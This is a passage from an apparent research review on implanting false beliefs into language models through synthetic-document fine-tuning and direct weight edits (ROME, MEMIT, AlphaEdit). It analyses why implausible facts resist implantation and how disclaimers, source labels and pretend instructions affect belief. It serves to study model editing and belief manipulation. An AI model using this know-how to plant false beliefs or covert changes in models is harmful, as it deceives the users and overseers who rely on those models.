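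### Predicting success from prior probability

If implausible facts resist implantation because they start further from being believed, a fact's starting probability should predict how strongly it resists. The 24-fact comparison by Slocum and colleagues fits this well, since the unedited model's probability for the false option predicted later belief with an r² near 0.6. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results, and the toy model of training predicts roughly that shape. In the toy model, the same amount of training raises each fact's log-odds by a similar amount, so facts that started near 50% end near the top of the curve, facts that started very low stay near the bottom, and those in between fall on the steep part.

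Credibility screening predicts the same correlation, but two details suggest that the edits are too weak. One is that the model's explicit plausibility ratings predicted success less well than its probabilities did. If the model discounted documents according to how plausible it judged the claim, we might expect its ratings to predict success at least as well. This argument is weak, because a ten-point scale is coarse and a model's ratings may not reflect whatever influences its training.

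The other comes from work on facts that are not implausible. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) examines how quickly fine-tuning teaches a model to match terms with their identifiers. Some of these pairs were already latent in the model, as weak associations from pretraining that it could not reliably produce. Latent knowledge was the strongest predictor of rapid learning. The paper's tentative explanation is that shifting probability towards an answer that already has some is easier than building the association from nothing.

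An identifier is an arbitrary label, so a model has little reason to disbelieve it, yet a low starting probability still slowed learning. This shows that prior probability can matter without any screening. False facts such as the cube law differ from unfamiliar identifiers, though, because the model already has a strong rival answer to unlearn.

A sharper analysis of the 24 facts would compare their log-odds before and after training. In the toy model, two facts that start one unit apart finish at most one unit apart, because the dose moves both equally until the more plausible one slows near the top. If the language model also discounts the less plausible fact, the gap should widen. An r² cannot show this because it measures how closely the points follow a curve, not how steep the curve is.

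An r² of 0.6 leaves 40% of the variation unexplained. Noise in the tests, differences in document quality and differences in credibility could all contribute. Pairs of facts with equal prior probabilities and very different outcomes could reveal an effect of credibility, but a set of 24 facts may contain few such pairs.

### Facts that a model learns but does not use

In 2026, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception and related risks, described how it adapts the method for its own experiments. It usually trains on about 20.5 million tokens, nearly the same number as Slocum and colleagues, but uses about 9,600 long documents instead of 40,000 short ones. Apollo compared one, three, five and seven passes over the training documents while keeping the total number of tokens fixed. In several experiments, three passes produced the best recall and the largest change in behaviour,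 even though they used only a third as many distinct tokens as a single pass.

That agrees with Slocum and colleagues' finding that repetition could replace variety for plausible facts. It is less informative about egregious facts. One of Apollo's examples is the claim that European regulators prefer defensive programming, and a model has no strong reason to reject that claim.

Apollo's main difficulty was that models often learned a fact well enough to answer direct questions about it, but the fact had no effect on their reasoning or actions in later tests. To address this, Apollo left out the tag at the head of each document and, in some experiments, the ordinary web pages. It also made the documents more specific to the task, which greatly improved recall in some experiments. In Apollo's hypothetical example, the model has to rewrite TypeScript code. General documents about regulators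 might have no effect there, so a researcher could instead write documents about rewriting TypeScript services under European rules.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a similar gap for documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Training changed the sentiment of a model's answers to directly related questions, but not its answers to loosely related questions or its behaviour in downstream tasks. Slocum and colleagues had found that plausible implanted facts did influence practical tasks. The choice of tasks may explain the difference, since code for baking in a smart oven has to specify a temperature, while few tasks require a view on overdiagnosis.

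These failures make low scores on practical tasks hard to interpret. A model that ignores an implanted fact while writing code may have rejected the fact, or the task may not have prompted the model to recall it. Rejection is the less likely reason when the fact is plausible. The model may also fail to recall egregious facts, in addition to any resistance to them, so a fair comparison would need tasks that prompt recall of both kinds of fact equally well.

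### What a rising curve leaves open

The rising curves fit insufficient edit strength better than a strict screen, but the simplest version of that explanation predicts more belief than was observed. Suppose a fact that starts at a probability of one in a hundred reaches 50% belief after 5,000 documents, in the middle of the range where Slocum and colleagues saw belief emerge. The toy model then predicts that a fact starting at one in a million will reach 50% after about 13,000 documents, and that both facts should be above 95% by 40,000. But belief in the "ignore" comment was 80% after 40,000 documents, and belief across egregious facts was uneven.

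Something must therefore slow the less plausible facts down. Diminishing returns would do this without any screening, and so would graded discounting. With α set at 0.5 in the previous section's additive equation, belief in the one-in-a-million fact would reach only about 31% at 40,000 documents and 99% by 80,000. In the toy model, if each document for the less plausible fact counted for 30% of its normal effect, belief would also be about 31% at 40,000 documents, then 91% at 80,000. These figures are illustrative, but the two explanations give the same figure at the top of the tested range and differ by only eight points at twice as many documents, so testing four document counts can reveal little about the cause.

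The small number of facts makes such differences harder still to detect. Wang and colleagues used four per category, and Slocum and colleagues used an average of six. When a category includes facts about both cakes and gravity, its average can rise because the easy facts improve while the hardest one stays the same.

One of Slocum and colleagues' smaller experiments counts against a purely additive account, in which every intervention promoting a fact adds to its log-odds. When models already trained on the documents were also given a system prompt containing arguments for the same false fact, belief in subtle and pre-cutoff facts rose slightly, but belief in egregious facts fell significantly. The prompt may have drawn attention to the claim and led the model to compare it with other knowledge, which would be credibility screening at the time of answering. It could also have made the model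 treat the conversation as role-play, or clashed with what the model had learned from the documents.

Training on more documents can also change more than the implanted fact. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) show that document training can make a model credulous about things the documents never mention, an effect they call reality drift. They trained models that had already been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After training on documents about an unrelated behaviour, Qwen3-14B put the probability that Harry Potter is real at 55%, up from 1%.

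If training lowers a model's general resistance to false claims, a dose-response curve could rise because credibility screening is weakening. Nutter and colleagues also trained the model on five false facts, and these results give some reason to doubt that such weakening explains the later part of the curve. They measured drift by the gap between the probabilities of being real that the model gave to real and made-up entities.

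| Qwen3-14B, average over five false facts | Belief in the implanted facts | Gap between real and made-up entities |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 87 points |
| Partway through training | 84% | 60 points |
| After training | 93% | 67 points |

Most of the damage had happened by the time belief reached 84%. Belief then rose another nine points while the gap partly recovered, so growing credulity about entities does not explain the last gains, though it could have contributed to the earlier ones. In Nutter and colleagues' experiments on trained behaviours, putting a fixed tag at the start of each document removed much of the drift, cutting belief in made-up entities from 59% to 28%. Slocum and colleagues used such a tag, so reality drift is less of a concern in their sweep than in training without one.

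Training on fewer documents reduces some side effects but also weakens belief in the implanted fact. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines how document training biases a model's internal activity towards the implanted subject, even when the model processes unrelated text. Using fewer documents reduced this bias but also affected the belief score. When Slocum and colleagues cut the corpus from 40,000 documents to 8,000, the model brought up the implanted subject less often but also believed the fact less.

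## Making direct weight edits more numerous or larger

Researchers can also test whether edits are too weak by editing the weights directly, because they compute the change and can choose its size. This method uses no documents, so the model has no suspicious text to discount during training, and any credibility screening would have to happen while the model is answering.

### Keys, values and a constrained change

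The usual methods, called locate-and-edit methods, target a language model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, whereas attention layers move information between tokens. The methods alter the weight matrix W at the end of a feed-forward layer, which acts as a lookup table. A vector k representing the subject (the key) goes in, and a vector Wk carrying information about that subject (the value) comes out. Such a method would change the model's answer for the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F as follows.

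1. It runs the model on text that mentions the subject and records the input to W at the subject's last token. This is k.
2. It leaves the weights alone and uses gradient descent to search for an output v that would make the rest of the model answer "450°F".
3. It computes a change Δ that makes (W + Δ)k equal or close to v, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

ROME, an early method, edits one fact in one layer and requires an exact match with v. Its successor MEMIT spreads many edits over several layers and balances accuracy on the new facts against preserving the old ones. The method in *AlphaEdit* (2024) protects old knowledge more strictly by collecting keys for a large sample of other knowledge and confining Δ to directions that those keys barely use.

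A simplified case with one key shows where the strength of an edit comes from. Suppose Δ minimises the squared distance between (W + Δ)k and v, plus a penalty of λ times the squared size of Δ. The edit then moves the output a fraction s of the way from Wk to v:

s = |k|² / (λ + |k|²)

If λ is one ninth of |k|², the edit moves the output 90% of the way to v, and a smaller λ moves it closer. Including n copies of the same edit replaces |k|² with n|k|² in both places. Ten copies move the output 99% of the way, but adding copies can never move it past v. To move it further, the researcher has to multiply Δ by a constant or choose a more extreme v, for example by loosening the usual cap on how far v can be from the original output.

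This formula doesn't depend on whether the new fact is credible, but some facts could still be harder to edit than others. In AlphaEdit, only the part of k outside the protected directions counts. If that part holds a tenth of |k|², the same λ takes the edit 47% of the way instead of 90%. An edit about gravity might lose more of its key this way than one about cake baking, because gravity has more in common with other knowledge. A heavily reinforced fact might also need a more extreme v, so a cap that works for cake baking could be too tight for gravity. In both cases, the edit would be too weak.

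### More rewrites of the same claim

Slocum and colleagues tested whether AlphaEdit would work better with more edits. They split each universe context into single-sentence claims and had a language model recast each claim as a subject with an old answer and a new one. They then increased the number of distinct rewrites per claim, but this did not consistently improve the results.

AlphaEdit also performed poorly on plausible facts, so this failure is not evidence of credibility screening. Slocum and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the edit format. One claim they tried to implant was that a 2022 abortion amendment in Kansas passed by 52% to 48%. If the rewrite uses only "the amendment", the model can't connect it to the rest of the story. If it includes the full context, the vector at the subject's last token also carries information about the words before it, so the edit attaches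 the new answer to a mix of the subject and its context.

The test also provides little evidence about whether the edits were too weak, because it varied their number but not their size. If each edit already moved the output most of the way to v, adding more edits would mainly cover more wordings. A larger edit might still have worked better, although it would not have fixed the format.

### History facts that barely moved

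Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, applied AlphaEdit to 13 models using 1 to 10,000 training examples. They concluded that knowledge of history is harder to update than knowledge of biology, economics or physics, and sometimes barely changes even with many examples. This looks like a subject-specific barrier that more examples cannot overcome.

However, each subject had only one fact. The history edit moved the signing of the Declaration of Independence from 1776 to 1777. The others moved the discovery of DNA's structure from 1953 to 1955 and the publication of general relativity from 1915 to 1920, and made the Phillips curve relate wages to productivity instead of inflation to unemployment. A one-year error about the Declaration is no more absurd than a five-year error about relativity, so low credibility probably doesn't explain why history stood out. But 1776 is an unusually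 famous year, and pretraining has probably reinforced it more than the other dates.

The individual results are also less uniform than the conclusion suggests. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the edited fact on questions of intermediate generality. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The scores are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that each test had only about 24 questions.

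| Subject | Llama 3 8B, 1 example | Llama 3 8B, 1,000 examples | Llama 3.3 70B, 1 example | Llama 3.3 70B, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 21 | 21 | 21 | 25 |
| Economics | 29 | 21 | 21 | 50 |
| History | 4 | 13 | 8 | 58 |
| Physics | 13 | 13 | 25 | 29 |

In the 8B model, history scored lowest at first, but none of the other subjects improved. In the 70B model, history improved the most and finished highest. But on the broadest questions, history rose only from 4% to 21%, while biology rose from 21% to 58%. A fixed screen against the history fact would not explain why the result depends so much on the model and the type of question.

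Luo and colleagues also tried MEND, which trains a separate network to compute edits. On the broadest questions, going from 1 to 1,000 examples raised history from 10.3% to 12.6%, biology from 35.2% to 38.9% and physics from 25.3% to 28.7%. In log-odds, the gains are 0.23 for history, 0.16 for biology and 0.17 for physics. History started lower but responded at least as well, as we would expect if the edit were too weak. However, the gains are tiny, and economics fell over the same range.

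Adding more examples may not always have made the edits much larger. With AlphaEdit, the scores for 1,000 and 10,000 examples are almost always identical. Luo and colleagues measured how far editing shifted the models' internal representations, using a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. The average shift grew from 0.05 with one example to 0.51 with 100 and 0.63 with 1,000, but was still 0.63 with 10,000. Since the extra examples didn't increase the shift, the flat scores can't show how the models would respond to a larger edit.

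### Suppressing a fact without replacing it

An edit can change a model's answer while leaving the original fact in place. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ROME and MEMIT edits to three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A typical edit made a model say that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. After editing, the models preferred the original answer in fewer than 2% of cases in most settings, and in 7% at most.

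The researchers then trained masks, which set selected weights in an edited layer to zero, to restore the original answers while zeroing few weights. They trained one mask per model and method on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 others. Zeroing between 4.5% and 15.3% of the layer's weights made the models prefer the original answer again in 68% to 82% of the test cases. The mask could not have stored the original answers to edits outside its training set, so most of that information must still have been in the model.

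Their explanation is that the edited layer emits an unusually strong signal, which later attention layers pick up at the expense of the original fact. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the new answer was 35 times the normal level, while the later feed-forward layers behaved much as before. The mask removed the excess attention. When the researchers applied the mask during editing instead, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so the edits depended heavily on the weights it removed.

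Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, reached a partly similar result by measuring how much each layer contributed to the old and new answers. Attention in the middle and later layers did most to promote the new answer. Unlike Holmov and colleagues, they found that feed-forward layers helped suppress the old one.

A small calculation shows why suppression matters for implausible facts. Suppose the original knowledge contributes 6 units of log-odds towards "radium" and the edit contributes 10 towards "krypton". The net 4 units in favour of krypton give it a probability of 98%. If a challenging prompt halves the edit's contribution, the net becomes −1 and the probability falls to 27%. If pretraining had reinforced the original fact more, so that it contributed 9 units, the same edit would give krypton a probability of 73% in ordinary use and 2% under challenge.

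Even if the model never judges whether a claim is credible, an edit could therefore seem to work but fail when someone questions it, especially when the original fact is well established. Cao and colleagues found that ordinary edits can fail this way. In LLaMA2-7B, every ROME edit they tested worked on the original prompt, but only 3% survived one type of prompt that cast doubt on the new fact, and 41% survived another. A stronger edit might survive more of these prompts.

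Holmov and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit or synthetic document fine-tuning, so facts implanted by those methods may not depend on the same mechanism. They also did not compare plausible and implausible edits. If suppression causes resistance, the mask should restore the original answer most easily when the new answer is implausible.

### Well-connected facts that break easily

*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence against the assumption that links to other knowledge hold a fact in place. The idea that edits are too weak often relies on this assumption. The researchers built a network of 432,562 facts from Wikidata and used low-rank adapters to train models on plausible false replacements, such as Lyon for the capital of France. They then checked facts up to five links away that the model had previously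 answered correctly.

Zhang and colleagues call a fact popular if its answer is also the answer to many other facts. All four models were more likely to start getting popular facts wrong. Training on a false replacement for a popular fact also tended to cause more errors elsewhere. They suggest that popular facts share more of the mechanism the model uses to retrieve facts, so changing one disturbs the others. Links between facts may therefore spread errors as well as provide support.

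But breaking a fact is easier than replacing it with a particular falsehood. This study counted any wrong answer as an error, whereas implanting cubic gravity requires the model to adopt the cube law. The study also measured the popularity of the answer rather than of the whole fact, so an obscure film's country of origin would count as popular if the answer were the United States. The measure therefore doesn't capture how heavily pretraining has reinforced a particular fact, such as the inverse square law.

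### Invented changes and real ones

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares edits that contradict established facts with edits that reflect real changes in the world. It tests whether edited models can use the new fact in questions that require several steps of reasoning. After ROME edits, five models answered 17% to 24% of these questions correctly when the edit contradicted established facts, and 42% to 55% when it reflected a real change. Mao and colleagues conclude that models more readily accept knowledge that resembles a plausible update.

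The edits did not succeed more often when the changes were real than when they were invented. ROME implanted nearly all facts of both kinds in four models, and in Mistral-7B it implanted 86% of the invented changes but 57% of the real ones. Any advantage from plausibility appeared when the models had to reason with the new fact.

The two sets of questions also differed in difficulty. About 62% of the questions about invented changes needed three or more steps, compared with 24% for real changes. Llama3-8B answered 59% of the individual steps correctly for invented changes. If every step succeeded independently at that rate and all the longer questions had three steps, the model would answer 26% of the questions about invented changes correctly and 32% of those about real changes. The observed scores were 21% for invented changes and 46% for real ones, so this rough calculation leaves most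 of the gap unexplained. Some models may also have learned about the real changes in pretraining, which would make those edits easier to use even if the models did no credibility screening.

Another of Mao and colleagues' comparisons, however, is evidence against a simple credibility screen. Falsehoods about common knowledge were easier to implant than falsehoods about specialised topics, and they generalised better to related questions. A model should recognise falsehoods about common knowledge more easily, so such a screen should have produced the opposite result. The specialised falsehoods may have been harder to implant for other reasons, such as unfamiliar terms, and there were only 100 of them, compared with 968 about common knowledge.

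### Larger edits and damage to other knowledge

If direct edits are too weak, they can be made larger, but damage to the rest of the model limits how much larger. In Mao and colleagues' tests, ROME left only 42% of Llama3-8B's answers to unrelated questions unchanged, even at ordinary strength. Holmov and colleagues found that single ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's average perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.8 to 44.5.

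Increasing the number of edits can do even more harm. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, AlphaEdit with ten examples cut the general accuracy of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from 73% to about 25%, which is chance level. Llama 3 8B mostly kept its general accuracy of 63%, and the 70B model kept its 81%, so the amount of editing that damages a model varies widely.

This damage can also be mistaken for successful editing. Several of the broken Mistral and Gemma models scored exactly 46% on biology and history, 54% on economics and 58% on physics. They were probably choosing the same option letter every time, so the scores show how often that letter was correct. Such different models would be unlikely to reach the same four scores by learning the edited facts.

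None of these studies varied the size of the weight change separately for plausible and implausible facts. Slocum and colleagues varied the number of rewrites, Luo and colleagues varied the number of examples, and Mao and colleagues compared types of fact without changing the strength of the edit. Multiplying a finished Δ by different constants would change only its size, but the results would be meaningful only at sizes that leave the model's other knowledge largely intact. If implausible facts need larger edits than that, direct editing will fail to implant them even without credibility screening.

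## Training on documents marked as false or given different sources

Dose-response curves alone may not separate the two explanations. A more direct test keeps the fact and the number of documents fixed and changes only how credible the documents look. The model then has the same distance to cover in every run. In the additive equation, b and N stay the same, so any difference in belief must come from γ, the effect of each document. If only distance matters, a paper by an unknown author should implant the cube law as well as one from a famous physics institute.

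The trained models all answer the same unlabelled questions, so the comparison tests for screening during training rather than while answering. It isn't perfectly controlled, because the models also learn from the text of the warning labels. For example, a note that gravity does not really follow a cube law casts doubt on the document but also gives the model correct information about physics.

### Learning which sources to trust

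Language models can learn to treat sources differently. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about them. Other training examples were definitions stating which alias belonged to whom, each containing one of two meaningless six-character strings. Definitions with the first string always agreed with the questions and answers, while those with the second never did.

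The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. The model later answered more questions correctly about aliases whose definitions carried the reliable string. Since both strings were random, the model must have learned the difference in the first stage. The effect was small but consistent across 20 repetitions, and it was larger in bigger models.

This screening did not show up in the training loss. The model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well but made more use of the reliable-looking kind. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a possible reason in the gradients, which determine how training changes the weights. Training on a reliable-looking definition moved the weights in a direction closer to the one that would improve answers to related questions. This weakens the objection to screening based on the toy model, in which training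 pushes hardest on the least probable claims. The objection is not decisive because a large change to the weights can still do little to improve those answers.

But the experiment was artificial, and trust alone doesn't easily explain one result. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, definitions marked with a third string that the model had never seen worked better than those marked with the reliable one. In another test without the first stage, they replaced the strings with "is" and "is not". The model answered questions about names better after training on the "is" definitions, but not questions about attributes such as the country where a person had lived.

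Evidence from pretraining is mixed. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with each page's web address needed 60 billion tokens to match the performance of ordinary pretraining on 100 billion tokens, as measured on nine tasks.

Labels giving each page's educational quality made no noticeable difference. If models weighted documents by quality, we might expect an explicit score to help, unless they could already judge quality from the text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) suggests that web addresses may help a model prioritise useful sources, or may only help it organise what it reads. Topic labels worked about as well as web addresses in those experiments, which fits the second explanation better.

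Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, put conflicting information from invented sources in the prompts of 13 open-weight models. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's information could reverse the preference. A training corpus repeats its claim thousands of times, so a similar preference might not survive fine-tuning.

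### Famous, invented and missing sources

Slocum and colleagues tested whether apparent credibility matters for implanted facts. They took their finished documents and had Claude make four edited versions:

- One replaced the invented people and institutions with well-known, credible ones.
- One replaced them with believable invented ones.
- One removed affiliations and other marks of credibility altogether.
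- One replaced technical language with lay terms.

The first three versions implanted the facts equally well. Lay language lowered belief on some tests, particularly the side-by-side test.

The lay-language result could be a sign of screening, since technical language can make a claim look authoritative. But the accounts in the side-by-side test are highly technical, so a model trained on lay documents may have had more trouble connecting those accounts with what it had learned. Rewriting the documents in lay language also changed them much more than changing the names had, and often made them more generic.

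The null result for names is clearer evidence against screening by source. It makes it unlikely that the gravity claim resisted implantation because it lacked a respectable source. But the range of sources was narrow and didn't include a satirical website or a known fraud, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would treat a disreputable source. A famous name may also add little credibility, because anyone can write a document that quotes a Stanford professor.

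### Documents labelled as false

Slocum and colleagues tested a much stronger cue, a disclaimer at the top of every document saying that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it into the training data to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false account and pointed out which parts were untrue. Both disclaimers lowered belief in egregious facts but had little or no effect on the other categories.

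Making the warning more conspicuous didn't change this. In one variant, each document included a statement that it was a fake from "Makebelievistan", and belief still fell only for egregious facts. The researchers also trained models on invented conversations between a user and an assistant, with a warning in either the user's message or the assistant's reply. The warning in the user's message worked slightly better, but again only against egregious facts.

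The models could understand the disclaimers. When Slocum and colleagues asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised them as false. During training, the models either did not use this ability or used it without any effect on what they learned.

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found that marking documents as false had even less effect in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. One set of about 10,000 documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Others described invented people and things, including a dentist in Portland. The marked versions began and ended with strongly worded warnings. The table shows how often the trained model treated the claims as false.

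| Subject of the documents | Trained on unmarked documents | Trained on marked documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's Olympic victory | 22% | 22% |
| An invented dentist | 30% | 0% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% |
| 50 other invented subjects | 7% | 12% |

The dentist's 30% has a margin of error of 20 points either way, so it doesn't show that warnings increase belief. The Sheeran result is more informative. Penman tested the model every five steps and found that its belief gradually rose during training and that the warnings did little to slow the rise. Graded discounting predicts that belief would rise more slowly with the marked documents.

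Qwen3-8B could learn the content as fiction. Penman built a separate module that alters each training step so that the model learns to treat what it reads as fictional. After training with this module on unmarked documents, the model treated the Sheeran claim as false 94% of the time and the dentist as fictional 76% of the time. Ordinary training on documents with warnings could in principle have produced a similar result but did not.

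### Recognising synthetic documents

Even without a disclaimer, a model might detect that researchers had made up the documents. Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama model to rate how synthetic 40 of the training documents looked. For most facts, it rated them as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents with an explicit warning, but training on them still changed its beliefs.

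The ratings show that a model can still learn from documents that are obviously synthetic. One round of revision also strengthened belief, even though Claude 4 Sonnet judged the revised documents to be more synthetic than the originals. However, a document can look synthetic without looking false, since a machine can write an accurate press release.

Models trained on a fact rated the documents about it as more realistic than the original model did. For two of the more plausible facts, they rated these documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. If a model does screen its training text, what it finds credible probably shifts during training, contrary to the simplest form of credibility-limited revision.

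Slocum and colleagues also tested whether knowing about the technique would help a model resist it. They trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of Wang and colleagues' article about synthetic document fine-tuning, with references to the facts they planned to test removed, and then implanted those facts. In a separate test, they put the article in the system prompt of models that already had implanted facts. Neither approach reduced belief in the facts. In the first test, the model may have known that such documents exist without recognising the ones it was trained on. The second result is evidence against the idea that general suspicion is enough to make a model screen out implanted facts while it is answering.

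### Retracting a false statement afterwards

A warning can also come after the claim. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) studied false statements that models make while reasoning and then sometimes take back. They trained the models with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat rewarded responses. The reward depended only on the final answer, so training also reinforced any false statements in responses that ended with a correct answer.

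The researchers turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question and measured how much more often the model chose it after the training step that reinforced it. The average increase across six models and two datasets was 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions the models never trained on.

Retraction made almost no difference. In the dataset where models often corrected themselves, the increase ranged from 3.28 to 4.95 points for retracted statements and from 3.39 to 5.03 points for the rest. The gap was at most 0.18 points in any model, and in one model the increase was slightly larger for retracted statements.

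This is weaker evidence against screening than it seems. A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so a later retraction cannot change how it processes the false statement, whereas a disclaimer at the top of the document could. The models had also produced these statements themselves, so few were likely to be as implausible to them as cubic gravity. The other options in the multiple-choice questions were false too, so a model could choose a retracted statement because it was familiar, without preferring it to the truth.

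### Why disclaimers affected only egregious facts

The egregious facts are the best evidence for screening in these experiments. One interpretation is that the model weighs a document's source and content together. A warning on a document about golf may have little effect because the claim is believable, whereas a warning on a document about cubic gravity adds to the model's existing evidence against the claim. Neither the warning nor the implausible content would then be enough alone, which would explain why the same disclaimer worked in only one category.

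A ceiling effect could produce the same pattern. Suppose the disclaimer lowers the log-odds of belief in every implanted fact by 2. The belief rate for a plausible fact would fall from 98% to 87%, while the rate for a less plausible one would fall from 73% to 27%. If the disclaimer lowered the log-odds by only 1, the first rate would fall to 95%, a change that is easy to miss, and the second to 50%. The disclaimer would be equally effective against both facts, but most of its effect on the plausible one would not show up in the belief rate.

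A uniform loss would still be a form of screening. The reader described earlier thinks there is a 1% chance that a source is a fabricator, so the documents multiply that reader's odds for any claim by 100. If a warning raises that chance to 7.4%, the documents multiply the odds by only 13.5, a loss of 2 in log-odds whatever the claim. So a ceiling effect would remove the evidence that models combine source and content, but not the evidence that the source has some effect on them.

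Comparing losses in log-odds may not settle the matter either. In the toy model of training, the amount of training that brings a one-in-a-million fact to 73% brings a one-in-a-hundred fact to 91%. If a disclaimer makes every document 15% less effective, the first fact falls to 51% and the second only to 89%. Although the disclaimer weakens both sets of documents equally, the less plausible fact loses almost four times as much in log-odds. This is because the more plausible fact had already reached the part of the curve where extra training adds little.

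Penman's results count against a large uniform loss, at least in Qwen3-8B. The model trained on unmarked documents accepted the Sheeran claim at most 78% of the time, so a disclaimer had room to produce a visible effect. A loss of 2 in log-odds would have raised the share of answers treating the claim as false from 22% to about 68%, and a loss of 1 to about 43%, but the share stayed at 22%. The results also fit poorly with the idea that models combine source and content, because a pop star winning an Olympic sprint is outlandish. However, the claim contradicts reports of one event rather than basic science, and the larger Llama model may respond to warnings differently.

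Results for individual facts would help, especially for the cake fact, which implanted well despite being classed as egregious. If disclaimers lowered belief in the cake fact much more than belief in subtle facts that implanted equally well, neither a ceiling effect nor a uniform discount would explain the difference.

### Pretending and compartmentalisation

Slocum and colleagues found one way to block implantation across all four categories. They trained a model on conversations whose system prompt gave the false account, labeled it as false, and instructed the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt and asked ordinary questions, the model did not believe the account.

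Without a warning, conversations implanted facts about as well as documents did, provided that the model trained on both sides of the exchange, so the conversational format does not explain the result. The results for documents show that the instruction to pretend does not explain it by itself either.

| Text added to the training data | Result with documents | Result with conversations |
|---|---|---|
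| None | Strong belief, except in some egregious facts | About the same |
| A warning that the content is false | Lower belief in egregious facts only | Lower belief in egregious facts only |
| An instruction to pretend the content is true | No belief in egregious facts, and much lower side-by-side scores | No belief in any category |

The researchers suggest that the model learned the facts as part of a role, leaving its ordinary, truthful behaviour unchanged. This compartmentalisation offers a third explanation of resistance, in which training can change the model as much as the documents require, but much of the change applies only in contexts like the training text.

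A small extension of the toy model shows how this could happen. Let the log-odds of "cube" be g in ordinary conversation and g + c in text with a particular marker, such as an instruction to pretend. Suppose c starts at zero and each training step on marked text raises g and c equally. If training continues until the model gives "cube" a probability of 99% in marked text, half of the total change in log-odds is in c, which does not affect ordinary conversation.

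A fact with a starting probability of one in a hundred ends up at 50% in ordinary conversation, while one that started at one in a million ends up at 1%. More training helps very little because the model already predicts the marked text well, so the updates are tiny. The less plausible fact therefore appears to resist implantation at any practical amount of training, even without any credibility screening. Disclaimers are also markers, so the same mechanism could explain why they affected egregious facts most.

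Real markers must differ in how much of the learning they absorb. The standard pipeline puts a fixed tag on every document, and Slocum and colleagues found that this did not greatly weaken belief. The instruction to pretend absorbed almost everything in conversations, probably because models can already play a role when given a system prompt to do so, whereas a meaningless tag doesn't trigger any existing behaviour. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* gave a tag that function by further training a model to accept tagged facts.

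Experiments on behaviour support the idea that the meaning of a marker matters. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English if the prompt was absent, but still often used capitals. In other experiments, prompts that described the unwanted behaviour suppressed it, while irrelevant prompts did not.

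Tan and colleagues' explanation describes something like a weaker edit. If the prompt already makes Spanish likely, Spanish answers are no longer surprising, and training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. In the toy model, each step is proportional to 1 − p, so a prompt that raises p, the probability of the false answer, to 99% before training starts would make each step about a hundredth of its normal size. The instruction to pretend might therefore have blocked implantation by weakening the edit, without the model keeping the false fact in a separate compartment.

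That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The longer disclaimer also summarised the false account, which should have made the rest of the document more predictable, but plausible facts still took hold. Tan and colleagues found that other system prompts could bring back the suppressed behaviour, so their models had learned it in some form. The two mechanisms can work together. Comparing the training loss with and without the instruction to pretend would show how much the instruction had weakened the edit.

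Compartmentalisation also complicates the usual tests of belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model may only be role-playing an implanted belief, or may hold it only in some contexts. It suggests that this depends mostly on the belief itself and less on how the model acquired it. The pretend experiment shows that the training context can also matter a great deal, because the same facts took hold in only one of the two versions of the conversations.

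Compartmentalisation is at best a partial explanation for the gravity model's results. The model used the cube law in ordinary physics problems, so it had not confined the law to marked text.

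## Edits that a model recalls and then rejects while reasoning

The gravity model used the inverse cube law in physics problems, and even in estimates of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets, yet it rejected the law when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the error in a passage. Either credibility screening during the answer or a weak edit could explain this inconsistency. A request to find the error implies that there is one, which could overturn a weakly held answer without any judgement about credibility. A model that objected to an implanted fact when nobody had hinted at an error would be better evidence of screening.

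### Recalling that Japan's official language is Swedish

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) describe cases in which a model recalls an edited fact and then rejects it while reasoning, in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*. Their method trains a model both to recite a new fact and to use it.

1. Gemini 3 turns the fact into a short news story. For the claim that baseball comes from Japan, archaeologists discover rulebooks dating to 1630.
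2. The model that is to be edited writes questions that need the new fact as an intermediate step, such as the slogan of the company that a certain person now runs.
3. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, answers the questions with the story in its prompt.
4. A second copy, the student, learns to match the teacher's answers through a low-rank adapter. The story is missing from the student's prompt nine times out of ten, so the student has to store the fact in its weights.

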